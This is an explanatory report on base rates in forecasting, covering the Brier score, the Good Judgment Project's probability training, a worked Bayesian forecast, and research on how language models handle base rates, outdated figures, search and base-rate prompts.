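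Even a diligent agency's risk scores will be somewhat out of date, because outcomes take years to observe. For a model that predicts arrests up to the age of 24, the full outcome isn't known for anyone younger, and a ten-year heart score needs ten years of follow-up. Khan and colleagues partly avoided this wait for PREVENT, whose participants they followed for an average of 4.8 years, by building the score from people observed at different ages. A ten-year forecast therefore relies on the assumption that people who are 50 now will, at 60, have the same risks as people who are 60 today.

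## Scored forecasts by people and AI models

A ten-year heart risk score takes ten years to check, but researchers can score a forecast about next month's election as soon as the result is out. Since 2011, forecasting tournaments have collected many such short-term forecasts. Some tournaments tested whether forecasts improve when people, and more recently AI models, start from a base rate.

### The Brier score

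The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which came from weather forecasting. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 90%:

- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
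- The event doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Many recent studies count only the first half of the sum, which halves every score, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On either scale, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

A low score can mean that the questions were easy. Someone who knows only the correct base rate b will average 2b(1 − b), which is 0.5 if half of the events happen but only 0.095 if 5% do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example, on the halved scale, with 50 rare events and 50 questions that are close to coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but does a little better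 than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.1, and so looks more accurate.

The score also measures errors in percentage points. An error of d adds 2d² to the expected score, so being wrong by 30 points adds 0.18. The American practitioners' estimate of a healthy woman's chance of breast cancer was about 20 times too high, but that error would have added less than 0.005. Mistakes about rare conditions therefore have little effect on scores in a tournament that uses this method.

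### An hour of training

The best evidence that base-rate advice helps people comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. All the volunteers had a university degree, and most were American men.

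In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to different conditions. Some received no training, some learned to imagine and compare scenarios, and some had about 45 minutes of training in probability. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the experiment and describes the probability lessons. Their acronym, CHAMP, stood for comparison classes (also called reference classes), historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. People learned to find events of the same kind and use their base rate, to be cautious with historical data, and to avoid biases such as base-rate neglect.

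The table shows the average Brier scores of people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in the year. The questions changed every year, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Tournament year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

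The lesson never took more than an hour, yet the improvement was statistically significant every year. But it was small next to the differences between people. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. In the first week of a question, the superforecasters averaged 0.25, while people working alone averaged 0.42 with training and 0.46 without it.

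### How much of the gain comes from base rates

The researchers wanted to win the tournament, so they taught everything they thought might help and didn't test the lessons separately. Scenario training, which had no lesson on reference classes, improved scores by 11% in the first year, about as much as probability training did. In the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues analysed, which included people working in teams, probability training had a small advantage. Scenario training also included a warning against predicting too much change, which for many questions amounts to following the base rate of no change.

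If base rates were behind the gain, training should have helped most in a question's first days, when there was little news to go on. Mellers and colleagues raised this possibility, but their results don't clearly support it. In the second year, training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.04 in the first week and 0.02 in the last, but trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week.

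Chang and colleagues have more direct evidence from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Comparison classes were cited in 580 explanations, and the forecasts with those explanations had an average score of 0.17, the best for any principle. Forecasts with explanations from untrained forecasters had an average score of 0.49.

This gap is far bigger than the effect of the training, so most of it must have another cause. Forecasters decided when to tick the box, and they would naturally have ticked it for questions with an obvious reference class. Many of those questions may have been about rare events, and so easy to score well on. Chang and colleagues describe these scores as adjusted for the difficulty of each question, but the adjusted averages for that year were close to zero for both trained and untrained forecasters, so the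 figures of 0.17 and 0.49 look like raw scores. The principle with the worst score was post-mortem analysis, at 1.04, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong.

Training may also have worked by making people try harder. In the first year, trained forecasters updated their answers to each question more often, which accounted for some of their advantage. Base rates probably contributed to the gain of 6% to 12%, but there is no good way to tell how much.

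### A worked forecast

A forecaster estimating the chance that computer science enrolment at a particular university will fall next year can start with the record of the past ten years. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, for example, enrolment rose nine times in a row and then fell once, so the base rate of a fall is 10%.

Most of that record comes from a boom that has ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of similar departments shrank last year. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the slump will continue and a 20% chance that it will end. The chance that a department shrinks is 70% if the slump continues and the old 10% if it ends, so the corrected base rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%.

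The forecaster then considers that this university is about to open a degree in artificial intelligence that will count as computer science. The forecaster guesses that such openings are half as common at departments about to shrink as at departments about to grow, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38, by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.69, or a forecast of 41%.

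If 41% is the right probability, this forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.48. A forecast of 10%, the ten-year figure, would have an expected score of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 for answering 50%. The 41% depends on guesses, though, and the forecaster could easily have got the trend wrong.

### Whether language models neglect base rates

Many people now ask language models such questions. These are programs like ChatGPT that produce text from patterns in a huge collection of writing. Early models made some of the same mistakes as people. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

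Later work is more favourable. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from four companies ten classic questions about beliefs, mostly from the research that Kahneman and Tversky started. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. However, the question listed under base-rate neglect is the Linda problem, which instead tests whether people rate a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone.

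*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o could combine base rates with evidence to judge which of two people was more likely to be a doctor. Both models did well compared with 294 human participants. The paper mainly examines whether a model that uses a base rate also condemns a person for doing so.

The evidence on this point is limited, because all these models date from 2025 or earlier and none of the studies repeats the engineer problem in a form that measures how much weight a model gives the base rate. A researcher could easily measure this by giving a model both versions of the problem in separate conversations and comparing the odds. A new description would be better, since Jack's appears in many textbooks and a model may have learned the expected answer.

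A model's imitation of a person can't replace the person's own answers, either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had six models predict individual people's answers to a series of classic problems. On the base-rate problem, the predictions had almost no correlation with the real answers (−0.02 to 0.07).

### Out-of-date figures in a model's answers

A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and has no later information without a search tool. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to work out which year models treat as the present. Averaged over 13 older models, that year was within about a year of the cutoff.

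Models can also give answers that were already out of date at their training cutoff. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models about political leaders, football coaches, company owners and other facts that change. One model with a cutoff in September 2022 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before the cutoff. Methods that used the models' confidence to detect outdated facts scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, while a detector trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Users see only the answer, so they can't rely on a confident tone to tell whether it is current.

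These facts have a single right answer that changes overnight, unlike population figures. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), demographic information goes out of date slowly, while in fast-moving fields half of what a model has learned may be invalid within six months. Student numbers are in between, as they can stay steady for years and then shift quickly.

AI models often get population figures wrong, and the main reason seems to be that they never learned most of the figures, rather than that their training data is old. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates, for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were right on 66% to 79% of the British and American questions in English, but on only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. If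 old training data were the main cause, the models should have done better on older figures, but they did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on figures from 2024.

*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested AI models on figures that change when the law does. The whole history of each number was known, so old values could be told apart from other errors. Two medium-sized models each gave an out-of-date value in 5.6% of the answers that the scoring program could interpret, and some other wrong value in about 90%. The models had no search access and the questions were about obscure legal details, so the error rate would be lower for well-known figures. But the study shows the risk of assuming that a wrong number is an old one.

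People usually need a base rate for a particular kind of person, which is even harder to estimate. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' probabilities with ten large American datasets, covering topics such as college degrees by sex and diabetes by age. A model scored 0 if it did no better than a simple guess, such as giving every answer equal probability, and 100 if it matched the data as closely as the survey's precision allowed. The best openly available models scored 41 on questions involving one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions involving two to five.

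On 63 of the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues also scored the method of giving everyone the national average. This scored 46, higher than any of the models did, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A user who asks one of these models for the chance that a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke has diabetes might therefore get a better estimate from the rate for all adults. The study doesn't cover the stronger models of 2026, which may do better.

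None of these studies tested forecasts of the share of students in each field. For such forecasts, the training cutoff may matter less than the delay in publishing official figures, because a model trained on data up to the end of 2025 could have learned the federal table of degrees for 2021-22 but not a later one.

### Search and prompts that start from a base rate

A search tool should help with out-of-date figures, and forecasting systems commonly use one. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues showed that models that could search the news came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that searches repeatedly and, after each step, updates a probability and a summary of the evidence for it. On 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the system beat the leading methods it was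 compared with, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the effect of search alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the results mixed and warns that an improvement may come from the search, the prompt or the way a system combines several forecasts. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. The tasks asked for rates among people with several characteristics at once, which few web pages list. Search can also return old numbers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that out-of-date passages steered models towards obsolete answers, because models tend to follow the text they are given over what they learned in training.

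Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of telling models to start from a base rate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they tried 38 prompts on four models without search, using 100 ForecastBench questions that came due in December 2024. One prompt asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" before the details of the case, then told the model to adjust from there. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen.

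On the halved scale, where the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.21, the first prompt lowered the score by 0.011 or 0.016, depending on the analysis, and the second by 0.014 or 0.019. In the main analysis, neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. In a second study with longer prompts, combining the base-rate instruction with a request to reason step by step made no difference.

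On the same scale, the Good Judgment Project's training, which is considered a success, improved people's scores by 0.01 to 0.025. The base-rate prompt's gain in the first study was about as large, so the prompt may help a little, but 100 questions are too few to confirm an effect of that size.

Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts worse by 0.025 to 0.03, a significant effect. That prompt also produced the most extreme answers, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question. The models may have treated each piece of evidence as stronger than it was, though Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test this.

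Developers still tell models to start with the base rate. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting systems, are to find the base rate for the reference class before looking at the specifics, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast. They don't include a measurement of how much this step helps, and models from late 2026 may already do it without being told.

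### Questions that somebody can check

Tournament organisers need questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, unlike most everyday judgements. Many of these questions have a base rate that is easy to find, such as how often a government falls within a year. Many of the questions Schoenegger and colleagues used were about whether a temperature, an interest rate or a share price would be higher in a week's time. The base rate for such a question is usually close to 50%, so telling a forecaster to start from it can hardly change the forecast.

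The mix of questions also makes results hard to compare. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites ForecastBench scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models. The models in the prompt study scored about 0.21 on questions from the same source. The difference probably comes more from the questions and the scoring than from the models.

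Tournament forecasters also have time, an internet connection and a reason to be accurate. Someone guessing whether a shy acquaintance studies computer science takes a few seconds, seldom looks anything up and may never learn the truth. Training that improves forecasts about foreign governments by 10% could help such a person less, because they may not notice that there is a base rate to look for. It could also help them more, because their untrained judgement is worse to begin with.

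Tournaments provide even less evidence about the effect of old figures. Forecasters can look up the latest number and revise their answers as the deadline approaches, so few final forecasts still rely on a ten-year-old base rate. No tournament seems to have compared the scores of people given a current base rate with those of people given an out-of-date one.
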